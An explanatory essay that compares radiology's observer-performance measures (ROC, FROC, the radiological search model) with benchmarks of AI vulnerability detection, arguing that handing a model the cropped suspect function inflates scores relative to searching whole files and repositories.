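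Free-response ROC (FROC) analysis lets the reader mark any number of places and rate each one. *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Observer Performance*, the manual for a software package by the imaging researcher Dev Chakraborty, calls these mark-rating pairs. The FROC curve plots the share of lesions correctly marked against the average number of false marks per image. The 16% improvement from circling was measured with a variant of this method that also penalizes false marks on images that contain a tumour.

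| Score | What the reader gives | Reader suspects only the vessel | Reader suspects both, but the vessel more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | One rating for the image | Success | Success |
| LROC | One rating and one location | Failure | Failure |
| FROC | Any number of rated marks | One missed nodule, one false mark | One found nodule, one false mark |

An FROC curve can also suggest why a program missed a flaw. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* (Ribli, Horváth and colleagues, 2018) tested a program on a small public collection of breast X-rays. The program found 90% of the cancers while making 0.3 false marks per image. At a lower threshold, with 3 false marks per image, it found all of them. It had therefore picked out every cancer as a candidate and missed some at the stricter threshold only because it rated them too low, which a single score for each breast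 would not have shown.

Readers can interpret FROC results only if they know the false-mark rate and the rule for counting a location as correct. Ribli and colleagues accepted a mark if its centre fell inside a box around the cancer. A recent paper, *Comparative evaluation of YOLO models for retained root fragment detection*, reports that the best model's sensitivity for tooth root fragments was 91.4% at 0.5 false marks per image.

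### The radiological search model

Chakraborty's radiological search model uses such ratings to estimate how well a reader finds lesions and how well the same reader judges them. It assumes that the reader first picks out a few suspicious sites in an image, then examines each one and decides whether to mark it. *The radiological search model (RSM)*, a chapter of Chakraborty's online book, describes the reader with three numbers:

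- *λ* (lambda) is the average number of false sites that the reader finds suspicious in each image. The actual number varies from image to image according to a Poisson distribution, a standard description of random counts.
- *ν* (nu) is the chance that the reader finds a given lesion suspicious.
- *μ* (mu) is the distance between the average ratings of real and false sites. Ratings of false sites follow a bell curve centred on 0, and ratings of real sites follow one centred on *μ*, both with a standard deviation of 1.

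The reader marks every suspicious site whose rating exceeds a chosen threshold. A site the reader never found suspicious gets no rating, so lowering the threshold can't make the reader mark it.

This limits how far the reader's ROC curve can extend. A healthy image contains no suspicious site with probability exp(−*λ*), so the false-alarm rate can't rise above 1 − exp(−*λ*). For an image with one lesion, the highest possible sensitivity is 1 − (1 − *ν*)exp(−*λ*), because the reader reports nothing only after missing the lesion and finding no false site either. *Lesion localization and classification performances*, a later chapter, defines search performance as the difference between these two limits:

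search performance = *ν* × exp(−*λ*).

This is the chance of finding the lesion multiplied by the chance of finding no false site. The chapter omits the minus sign when it first gives the false-alarm limit, but its later formulas require it. If images can contain several lesions, the chance of finding at least one replaces *ν*.

Classification performance is Φ(*μ*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. This is the chance that a randomly chosen real site gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. It ranges from 0.5, where the reader can't tell real sites from false ones, to 1.

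Two imaginary readers look at films that each contain at most one nodule. Both find an average of 0.5 false sites per film suspicious, and both mark the sites they rate above 1. Reader A finds 90% of the nodules suspicious but is only fairly good at judging them (*μ* = 1.5). Reader B finds 50% suspicious but judges them very well (*μ* = 2.5).

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Search performance | 0.9 × exp(−0.5) = 0.55 | 0.5 × exp(−0.5) = 0.30 |
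| Classification performance | Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86 | Φ(2.5/√2) = 0.96 |
| Share of nodules marked once the reader suspects them | 69% | 93% |
| Share of all nodules marked on whole films | 0.9 × 69% = 62% | 0.5 × 93% = 47% |

Each reader makes about eight false marks per 100 films. Reader B would do better on a test that pointed out every nodule, but a hospital that wants someone to read whole films should prefer reader A. This assumes that pointing out a nodule does not change how the reader judges it, and the experiments with marked features and circles give reason to doubt that assumption.

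The model's search performance combines localization and recognition, because search errors and recognition errors both lower *ν*. Its classification performance corresponds to judgment.

Search performance also depends heavily on how many false sites attract attention. If reader A found an average of two false sites per film suspicious instead of 0.5, search performance would fall to 0.12, below reader B's, although reader A would still find far more nodules. The measure becomes uninformative for something as large as a software repository. A reviewer who found ten harmless functions suspicious would score almost zero even after finding every vulnerability, because exp(−10) is about 0.00005.

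The three numbers depend on each other, since a faint lesion is harder both to find and to judge. Chakraborty compares this to searching the sky, where nobody mistakes anything else for the sun but someone looking for a faint star may have many false sightings. One version of the model allows for this by making *ν* rise and *λ* fall as *μ* grows.

In *Inverse dependence of search and classification performances in lesion localization tasks* (2012), Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms fitted the model to 11 sets of clinical readings. Readers who searched better tended to classify worse (average rank correlation −0.40). The area under the ROC curve rose with search performance but had no clear relationship with classification performance. The researchers suggest that radiologists may learn to make up for poor search with better classification, and that training and technology should focus more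 on search.

The fitting process may also have contributed to the negative correlation. The same readings supplied both estimates, so an error that made one too high could have made the other too low. An independent check would be to use eye tracking to identify the places each radiologist found suspicious, then ask the same radiologist to choose between pairs of real and false sites. Chakraborty attempted this and found it difficult, because a radiologist who has found a lesion once may remember it the next time.

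### Cropped images in medical AI

Knowing the location makes the task much easier for computer models of image readers. *Convolutional Neural Network Model Observers Discount Signal-like Anatomical Structures During Search* (2024) tested a neural network and two simpler models on simulated breast scans. On single-slice images with one possible location for the abnormality, all three had near-perfect scores of about 0.999. As the number of possible locations grew, their scores fell towards their full-search levels, and the neural network outperformed the simpler models. The simpler models raised many false alarms on normal anatomy, a weakness that was not visible in the test with one location.

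Extra locations make false alarms on an image much more likely. If a system wrongly reports 1% of sound locations and each sound image has 100 independent locations, it will raise at least one false alarm on 63% of those images.

Giving readers the location can also change which abnormalities seem hardest to detect. In *Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images* (2020), people who knew where to look detected a speck of calcium more easily than a larger mass. When they had to search a stack of images, the difference disappeared.

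Many tests of medical AI have told the system where to look. *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* (Syer, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 27 studies that compared computer systems with radiologists on prostate scans. In 16, the system classified regions marked in advance. In 10, it also had to locate the cancer, and in the remaining one it classified whole patients. Most of the systems used older machine-learning methods, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current AI performs.

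Marked regions are a fair test for a system that will only assess what a radiologist has already found suspicious. Syer and colleagues suggest that such a system could help decide whether a patient needs a biopsy. Its score would not measure how many cancers it could find without the radiologist.

In four of the studies in which systems located cancers, radiologists could similarly only accept or reject the areas that the system highlighted. In one of these, which used scans from five institutions, the system's help lowered the radiologists' sensitivity and raised their specificity. In another study, radiologists could also report other areas, and their sensitivity rose from 84% to 93% while their specificity rose from 56% to 66%. Those radiologists had only one or two years of experience, so the freedom to look elsewhere may not fully explain why the two studies' results differed.

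Researchers still test systems on cropped images. *A Hybrid Architecture for Benign-Malignant Classification of Mammography ROIs* (2026) reports 89% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a system tested on breast X-rays cropped around an abnormality. The paper acknowledges that this differs from screening. Because every crop contains an abnormality, the specificity measures how well the system recognizes harmless abnormalities, not how often it would raise false alarms on healthy tissue.

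Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared selected images with whole scans. They gave ten AI models a patient's history and asked for a diagnosis. In one condition the models also saw the images a radiologist had picked as the most informative, and in another they saw the complete series for 360 routine cases. All eight models that could process every image in the series scored lower with the whole scan than with the selected images, by 5.3% to 31.4%.

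With the selected images, the models didn't have to search through the series, but they still had to search within each image. The selected images were also still pictures, while the complete series were compressed video clips, so some of the loss may come from how the models handle long video. The models include GPT-4o and o3, which are well over a year old, and newer ones may lose less.

A whole image can also be harder for reasons unrelated to search. Many models shrink large images before processing them, which can erase a small abnormality such as a speck of calcium. A better search strategy can't recover what has been erased. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) tested a standard model on breast X-rays reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The model scored 93.4 out of 100 for breast density, a property of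 the whole breast, but 64.3 for individual findings.

Cropping can also remove useful information. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) asked models questions about medical images, showing them the whole image, a crop the model chose, or a crop based on the correct location. Even the correct crop lowered scores. The study attributes this to lost context, much as the 1980 experiment did for radiologists who saw a film in sections. However, its crops outlined organs, and many questions depended on information outside them, such as which side of the body the image showed. The result may not apply to a crop around a lesion when the only question is whether the lesion is cancer.

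A correct diagnosis from a whole image does not prove that a model found the abnormality. *XBench* (2025) tested whether models that label chest X-rays can also show where the labeled abnormality is. The models classified nodules and other small abnormalities well but located them poorly. One model's most strongly highlighted point fell on the abnormality in 38% of cases for nodules and masses, compared with 76% for an enlarged heart. This highlighting may not fully reflect what the model used to reach its answer.

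Another check is to remove the abnormality and ask again, as software researchers do with a patched twin. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) does this and finds that answers can stay the same. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) reverses the usual cropped test by naming an abnormality that is present in a chest X-ray and asking the model which square of a grid contains it, so the model only has to locate it.

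Marking where an abnormality is helps AI models, as it helped the trainee radiologists. In *Look & Mark* (2025), boxes drawn around abnormalities on chest X-rays improved the models' reports, even when the models had no medical training.

*CheXpercept* (2026) divides the reading of a chest X-ray into a sequence of visual tasks and can correct a model's earlier mistakes before testing the next step. Models still scored low even with those corrections, and models adapted for medicine did worse than general-purpose ones. Because the benchmark uses software to outline abnormalities, it covers only conditions that the software can outline reliably, which excludes collapsed lungs.

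## Tests that hand an AI model the suspect code

For years, software researchers tested AI systems by giving them a single function and asking whether it contained a vulnerability, much as Swensson tested radiologists by pointing out one feature at a time. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on the subject from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% defined the task this way. A system in such a test doesn't have to find the right file or function, but it still has to find the faulty line, which takes some searching when a function runs to hundreds of lines.

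### PrimeVul and its patched pairs

Researchers usually collect the functions for these tests from security patches. The early collections were unreliable because their creators labelled a function vulnerable whenever a patch had changed it, and patches often change sound code too. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that only 25% to 60% of the functions labelled vulnerable in four such collections really were. In one collection, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions were copies of functions in the training data.

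Ding and colleagues built a cleaner collection called PrimeVul. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one the patch changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. This left 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 sound ones. Models scored much lower on this collection. One measure combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. By that measure, the model StarCoder2 scored 68% on an older collection, BigVul, but 3% on PrimeVul, or 18% after training on PrimeVul's data.

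PrimeVul also matches 5,480 vulnerable functions with their patched twins. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so the general look of the code is little help in telling them apart. A model can get both versions right, call both vulnerable, call both sound, or get them the wrong way round. The 2024 results for two OpenAI models, which reasoned step by step before answering, were:

| | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called sound | Wrong way round |
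|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2% | 4.8% | 83.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

GPT-4 flagged 67% of the vulnerable functions, but it also falsely flagged 63% of the patched ones. GPT-3.5 flagged about 11% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the patched ones, so neither model could tell the two versions apart.

Newer models do better. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 200 PrimeVul pairs and separated noticing a flaw from confirming it. One agent proposed suspicious lines. A second agent, with no access to the first one's conversation, investigated each line and confirmed it as a flaw, ruled it out or marked it uncertain.

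| Model | Vulnerable functions where the first agent proposed a correct line | Vulnerable functions where the second agent confirmed one | Patched functions where the second agent confirmed a flaw | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 56% | 26% | 23% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73% | 57% | 61% | 29.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 69% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 77% | 66% | 52% | 39% |
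| Opus 5.5, second agent at higher effort | 77% | 73% | 54% | 42% |

The two agents' tasks correspond roughly to recognition and judgment. Qwen 3.8 lost more than half of the flawed functions between the two steps, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept most of them but raised false alarms in 61% of the patched functions. Their shares of correct pairs are only six points apart, so that score alone would not show this difference. The drop between the steps somewhat overstates failures of judgment, because a proposal only had to name a correct line, while a confirmation also needed an explanation that a separate judge model accepted.

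The agents were not limited to the code they were handed and could also read the rest of the repository. But Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 seldom looked further when proposing lines, averaging 0.3 and 2.3 tool calls per function, respectively.

*TREAT* (2025) reports a result very different from these. GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs right, more than twice Opus 5.5's share a year later. The gap probably comes from how the two tests present the pairs or count the answers, so it isn't good evidence of a difference in skill. In the same evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs.

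A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examined 2,394 correct yes-or-no verdicts and found wrong reasoning behind 30.3% of them. The models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version in fewer than 30% of their responses.

When a model fails on a single function, it has usually read the code correctly. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, reviewed one model's answers on 30 PrimeVul pairs, 10 of which it had judged correctly. Its statements about individual pieces of code were almost always right, and its mistakes were omissions and poor judgments. This was a small preliminary study, but its findings fit those of the two-agent test, where noticing a correct line was often not enough.

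### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable, because a single function often does not contain enough information to show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues drew 300 functions labelled vulnerable from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, three popular collections. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining them and concluded that 151 really were vulnerable. They needed information from outside the function to identify each of the 151.

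For example, one function in the study divides by one of its inputs and crashes if that input is zero. Whether the input can be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which may check for zero first. In nearly all of the 151 cases, the missing information was about either what other functions do or what inputs the function can receive.

The same problem affects functions labelled sound. The researchers examined 90 of them and, for 82, could imagine a reasonable program in which the function would be vulnerable.

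Word frequency may help explain why AI systems scored so well on these functions even if the functions do not contain the answer. Risse and colleagues trained a simple program using only how often each word appeared in a function. It scored 86% on BigVul, where the best published system scored 96%, and 62% on Devign, where the best scored 68%. High scores on those two collections are therefore weak evidence that a system understands vulnerabilities. On DiverseVul, the program scored only 11%, against 48% for the best system, so word frequency doesn't explain the results on every collection.

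The study did not sample PrimeVul, whose labels are more accurate. But better labels do not supply the missing context, and Ding and colleagues, who created PrimeVul, wrote that asking about a function on its own "may be asking an impossible question".

Testing a function without its calling code is more of a problem for measuring judgment than for measuring recognition. A reviewer who sees an unchecked division can notice that it might be dangerous without knowing anything else about the program, but needs the calling code to decide whether it is. A cautious model that answers "vulnerable" and a trusting one that answers "sound" may both have detected the unchecked division, but a yes-or-no test will mark one of them wrong. Risse and colleagues suggest letting systems abstain, giving them the whole repository, or asking them to state the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable.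 The last option would credit recognition without requiring a guess about the rest of the program.

### AISLE's test of April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model that had found vulnerabilities in widely used software. Within days, cropped tests were central to a public argument about how special the model was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort isolated the relevant code for some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized and gave it to small or cheap models. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

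Fort divides the work of such a system into stages. In scanning, the system chooses which functions to examine. In detection, it spots what is wrong in them, and in triage, it separates real flaws from false alarms. These stages correspond closely to localization, recognition and judgment. His main tests covered detection.

The first flaw was in a function in the operating system FreeBSD, which copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models this function and told them that it handled login credentials arriving over the network and that the length of the data came from the incoming message. Each model answered a single request, without tools. All eight reported the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

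The second flaw had been in OpenBSD, another operating system, for 27 years. It depends on how a comparison between two numbers behaves when they are very far apart. Fort graded the same eight models on how much of the problem they explained:

| Model | Grade |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C |
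| Codestral 2508 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | F |

Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but described the OpenBSD code as robust. DeepSeek R1 considered the comparison's unusual behaviour and dismissed it, which is closer to a failure of judgment than of recognition.

A third test used a short Java program that looks like a textbook vulnerability but is harmless, because the program discards the user's input before it can do any damage. Fort tried more than 25 models, and most of the larger ones wrongly reported a flaw. The article's summary says that every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 failed, but its appendix gives three of them a partial or borderline pass.

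#### The patched function

After the article appeared, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in FreeBSD's repaired function. Fort called this a fair test and, on April 9, added results for six models, each run three times on both versions.

| Model | Runs reporting a flaw in the vulnerable version | Runs reporting a flaw in the patched version |
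|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, completed only one run on the patched version and raised a false alarm there too.

With equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions, 18 of the six models' 30 reports were correct. If only 3% of functions were vulnerable, as in the full PrimeVul collection, about one report in 23 would be correct at the same reporting rates. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, since a function that recently had a flaw is more likely than most to draw a false report. These runs all concern a single function, so there is no reason to expect the same rates elsewhere.

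The most common argument behind the false alarms was that the length of the data could be negative and so get past the new check. It can't be negative, but the line that rules this out is in a file the models did not have. This looks like the problem that Risse and colleagues described. But Fort notes that the rules of C would make the check work even if negative lengths were allowed. A model that applied those rules could have rejected the argument using the function alone, so the missing file does not fully account for the mistake.

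#### The argument over what it meant

Fort described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, because they received the vulnerable function directly, often with hints such as advice to consider how numbers wrap around. The models had no tools, and Fort did not claim that they could find the flaws on their own or that Mythos was a weak model. He argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way, so a company could run cheap models over all the code and use the broader coverage to compensate for their weaker skill.

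Some coverage was less careful. The headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described small models as hunting the same bugs, although Fort had already done the search and given them the suspect code.

Critics focused on this point. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) argued that AISLE had described how the flaws worked as well as what kind of flaw to look for, and that confirming a known flaw is far easier than discovering one. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest too. In its own comparison, models did much worse when they had to examine whole files. Its criticism of the prompts applies more to the OpenBSD test than to the FreeBSD one, but most of the models failed the OpenBSD test even with the hint.

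In the LessWrong forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos ...*, one reader compared the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw" and took the 12 false alarms in 18 runs as a sign of terrible specificity. The false alarms also weaken the case for running cheap models everywhere, because examining more code produces more false reports. Fort answers that this is why a system needs a good triage stage, which may be right, but the test did not include one.

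Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out a similar gap in Anthropic's announcement, which left out how often Mythos wrongly flagged code. It cited the finding that models that catch nearly every real flaw also report flaws in patched code.

AISLE has an interest in the outcome. It has since written that it matches Mythos at finding previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Fort credits its system with more than 180 externally validated ones. That record is evidence that the complete system works, but it does not show how much of the result comes from the models and how much from the scaffold that selects what they see.

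### What a crop changes

Giving a model only the suspect code changes the task in at least five ways:

- It removes the search, so the score does not depend on whether the system would have reached the right place.
- It removes competing code, including sound functions that look more suspicious than the flawed one.
- It raises the expectation that a flaw is present, since people seldom pick out one function and ask about its security for no reason.
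- It lets someone who knows the answer choose which surrounding code and explanations to include.
- It removes the decision when to stop, because the system never has to choose between examining this function longer and moving on to the next.

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with accompanying text that set different expectations. One prompt might ask the model to check that the code met security standards, and another might ask it to list security threats. Every model's verdicts changed with the text. Alarming wording generally led the models to report more of the real flaws, but false alarms rose by nearly as much, so the share of reports that were correct hardly changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw.

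Cropping the code could raise sensitivity in the same way, without making the model better at distinguishing flawed code from sound code. Fort suspected that AISLE's prompt had done so to some degree. The study did not compare cropped with uncropped code, so it doesn't show how large the effect of cropping alone would be. Also testing the model on a patched version of the same code helps reveal this problem, because a model that reports a flaw only because the test suggests one will report it in both versions.

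The effect of chosen context is harder to predict. In their main study, Liu and Gao gave 11 model configurations notes about the code they were auditing, some true and some false. True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Falsely saying that a missing safety check was in place lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

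These results suggest that accurate notes about individual operations inflate scores less than one might expect. AISLE's explanation was different because it told the models where the dangerous value came from, information that Risse and colleagues found is often missing from the function itself. Supplying it made the FreeBSD question fairer, but a system working alone would have had to realize it needed this information and then find it.

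Even when a model is given a single function, its results depend on how long it looks. On 30 of the pairs that Pinzger and colleagues used, Opus 5.5 proposed a correct line in 80% of the vulnerable functions at medium effort. At a higher setting, which took 4.7 times as long, it did so in 97%, but a larger share of its proposals were wrong. An agent searching a whole repository can't spend that much time on every function, so it has to choose which ones to examine closely.

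### When the crop leaves out the evidence

Showing a system only part of the code can also make it look worse than it is. The *ChainVul* benchmark (Sun, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) identifies the code needed to understand each of 1,000 real vulnerabilities. In 59.7% of them, that code extended beyond what the patch had changed, so a test built only from the patched code would have left some of it out.

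One of their examples involves two functions. The first calls the second to allocate memory for a list of messages. If the list has length zero, the second function returns nothing, and the first then tries to use a list that does not exist. The patch changes only the first function. If a model is given only that function, its input does not show that the second can return nothing.

Adding all the neighbouring code is not a good solution, because the first function has 67 direct callers and callees, and only one of them matters here. Sun and colleagues instead used a language model and a program-analysis tool to trace what they call a root cause chain, which consists of the statements involved in the flaw and the conditions that must hold for it to occur. The extracts were short, typically about 2,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and contained 97.4% of the essential statements.

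They then tested four models on vulnerabilities where the fuller extract differed from the patched code. The fuller extract raised the share of pairs the models got right by 5.9% to 15.8%. The benefit depended on the type of flaw. A wrong calculation is often visible where it happens, while a use-after-free vulnerability often involves code in several places. Function-level tests therefore probably understate ability more for some types of flaw than for others.

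Missing context can cause false alarms as well as misses. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* found that tools that only partly traced the connections between functions often raised false alarms as a result.

ChainVul's fuller extracts still contain only selected code. Sun and colleagues used the patch and public reports about each vulnerability to decide what to include. To test whether agents could gather the same material themselves, they compared ordinary agents with agents that could see only the relevant code in the repository. Hiding the rest helped only slightly. In a sample of 100 vulnerabilities, ordinary agents had read 95.6% of the essential statements for the flaws they reported and 87.2% for the ones they missed.

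Most of those misses therefore look like failures of recognition or judgment. This seems to conflict with Smyth and colleagues' experiment, where agents often skipped whole files. But the agents in ChainVul may have started from code near the flaw, because the researchers gave them the same patch-based and fuller extracts as the models. If so, the reading figures are weak evidence of how well an agent would locate the relevant code in an unmarked repository.

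### Four ways to count a report as correct

The score also depends on what counts as finding the flaw. Sun and colleagues sort existing benchmarks' rules for this into four types and use a two-function example to show how each can fail. The first function contains a second, unrelated flaw of the same class that shares a line with the first flaw.

| What the rule checks | A report counts as correct if it | Problem in the example |
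|---|---|---|
| Existence | Says that the code is vulnerable | It accepts a report about the unrelated flaw |
| Location | Names the right file, function or line | Both flaws involve the same line |
| Category | Names the right class of weakness | Both flaws belong to the same class |
| Reasoning | Gives the same reasoning as the reference answer | It rejects a correct report that traces the flaw in a different order |

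ChainVul uses a fifth rule, applied by a language model. A report must mention every essential statement and satisfy every condition in the root cause chain, in any order. When people checked 400 reports, their verdicts matched the existence rule in 35% to 58% of cases, depending on which model had written the reports, and matched ChainVul's rule in 66% to 78%. Despite the remaining disagreement, ranking the four models by the human verdicts did not change their order on this sample.

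The scoring rule for patched code matters just as much. ChainVul counts a report on the patched version as a false alarm only if it describes the flaw that the patch repaired, so a system can invent other flaws there without being penalized. Pinzger and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 under both a strict and a lenient rule. When any confirmed flaw in the patched version counted as a false alarm, the model got 42% of pairs right, or 36.5% if it also had to identify the original flaw correctly. It got 75.5% right under the lenient rule, which ignored unrelated reports on the patched version and accepted a correct explanation even if it named the wrong line. Much of that difference comes from reports of other flaws in the patched functions, some of which may be real.

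## One flaw shown in a function, a file and a whole codebase

The FreeBSD flaw that small models recognized in AISLE's isolated-function test is in a function of about 58 lines. Its file has 1,653 lines, and FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million. The OpenBSD flaw is in a 179-line function in a 4,461-line file. Since Anthropic publicized the two flaws in April 2026, several groups have given models the same flawed code with much more code around it. Each flaw stays the same between these tests, so differences in detection must come from the surrounding code, the model, the instructions, the scoring or chance.

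Giving a model a whole file makes it harder to tell localization failures from recognition failures. A program can place all 1,653 lines in the model's context at once, so a miss could mean that the model passed over the function or that it examined it without recognizing the flaw.

### The file against the function

In April 2026, Semgrep tested five models on the whole file and on the flawed function alone, running each combination eight times. The table shows in how many of the eight runs the main finding was the flaw, or at least the function containing it. The figures in brackets count additional runs in which the model named the right function only after another finding.

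| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (+7) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 (+2) | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4 | 0 (+1) | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 (+1) | 7 | 1 (+7) | 8 |
| Total of 40 runs | 2 (+8) | 35 | 1 (+10) | 31 |

These counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ slightly from its totals and its prose. GPT-5.4 twice named the right FreeBSD function first and explained part of how the overflow happens, although the article opens by stating that no model found either flaw without extremely revealing hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats that no model correctly identified either flaw in the whole files.

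The runs counted in brackets did reach the right function. In seven of its eight runs on the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 started with a wrong finding, then corrected itself and named the right function, so a person who read the whole answer would have seen it. On the OpenBSD file, the same model never mentioned the right function, yet it described most of the flaw every time it was given that function alone. This is the experiment's clearest sign of a failure to search within a file.

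Qwen 3.6 Plus had the opposite pattern, naming the right function in all eight runs on the OpenBSD file but in only one on the FreeBSD file. Skill at searching a file therefore seems to depend on the flaw as well as the model, so results on one flaw are a poor basis for ranking models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw even when given only the flawed function, so it failed at recognition or judgment. In one run, DeepSeek R1 described every part of the flaw but concluded that the code was safe, an error of judgment that the table counts as a miss.

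The function-only results probably look better than they should, because the models were told to look for a vulnerability and Semgrep did not test patched versions of the same functions. A model that sees only one function will also name the right function whenever it reports a flaw. This could inflate the FreeBSD scores more than the OpenBSD scores, because Semgrep gave credit on FreeBSD even without an explanation of the mechanism, while a run on OpenBSD had to describe at least one component of the flaw.

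Semgrep has a commercial interest in this comparison. Its *3.5x more true positives* describes using conventional program analysis to decide where a model should look, so poor results on whole files are a reason to buy Semgrep's product.

### What the extra code does

A larger experiment on a different flaw supports the same conclusion. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on a known flaw in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of code, and in 1 of 100 when given about 12,000. If the amount of code made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in 30.

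The model is well over a year old, so the direction of the change is more informative than the rates. The smaller test also produced 28 false reports, more than three for each correct one. The larger test included more code, which made the known flaw harder to find but gave the model more flaws to come across. It unexpectedly led Heelan to a similar flaw, which nobody had reported, in the code that handles logging off.

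David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos, including the two that Semgrep used. Each model made three attempts at each, and only 6 of the 54 attempts found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, a Claude model found it once and Kimi K2 never did. No model found the OpenBSD flaw.

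The Claude result is weak evidence about current models. David and Gervais call the model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The Kimi K2 version they used is about as old.

In most failed attempts, the model committed early to another plausible problem in the same file. On OpenBSD, for example, the models could search the right file but reported supposed mistakes in how it handles other parts of network messages. A model could submit only one finding for each file, so reporting a different problem left it no chance to report the intended flaw. David and Gervais scored whether the finding matched the intended flaw, so a report of some other real flaw could count as a failure.

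Two of the six flaws are in the same FFmpeg file, and at least once GPT-5.5 reported one of them while working on the other. It never found that flaw in the attempts meant for it. Radiologists who find one abnormality often miss the next, and *MultiVulnBench* reports a similar effect in code. It tested five models on 20,000 files containing zero to nine vulnerabilities each, and the share the models found fell sharply as the number in a file grew.

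File size alone does not explain which flaws the models missed. GPT-5.5 found one of the FFmpeg flaws in a 3,684-line file in two of three attempts. No model found the Linux flaw in a file of only 518 lines, because the harm it causes depends on code elsewhere in the kernel.

*SoK* (2025) found that language models detected vulnerabilities better in longer functions, and that the flaw's position within the function made no difference. But a long function is far shorter than most of the files in these tests, and its extra lines usually concern the same task. Adding code from other functions is less reliably useful. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) compared results with different amounts of code from related functions. Only three of its 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in all three, detection was better with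 less code.

The fuller extracts that Sun and colleagues used did help, but they contained only code selected to explain the flaw, so relevance seems to matter more than length.

### The same files in slices

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports much better results with two of the models that Semgrep tested. The model under test first divided the file into slices, and a separate agent then examined each one. The FreeBSD file became 42 slices, one of which was the flawed function. Nobody told the agents which slice had the flaw, and each could consult other files in the project.

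| Model and flaw | Whole file at once (Semgrep) | File in slices (Vidoc Security) | Function only (Semgrep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 |
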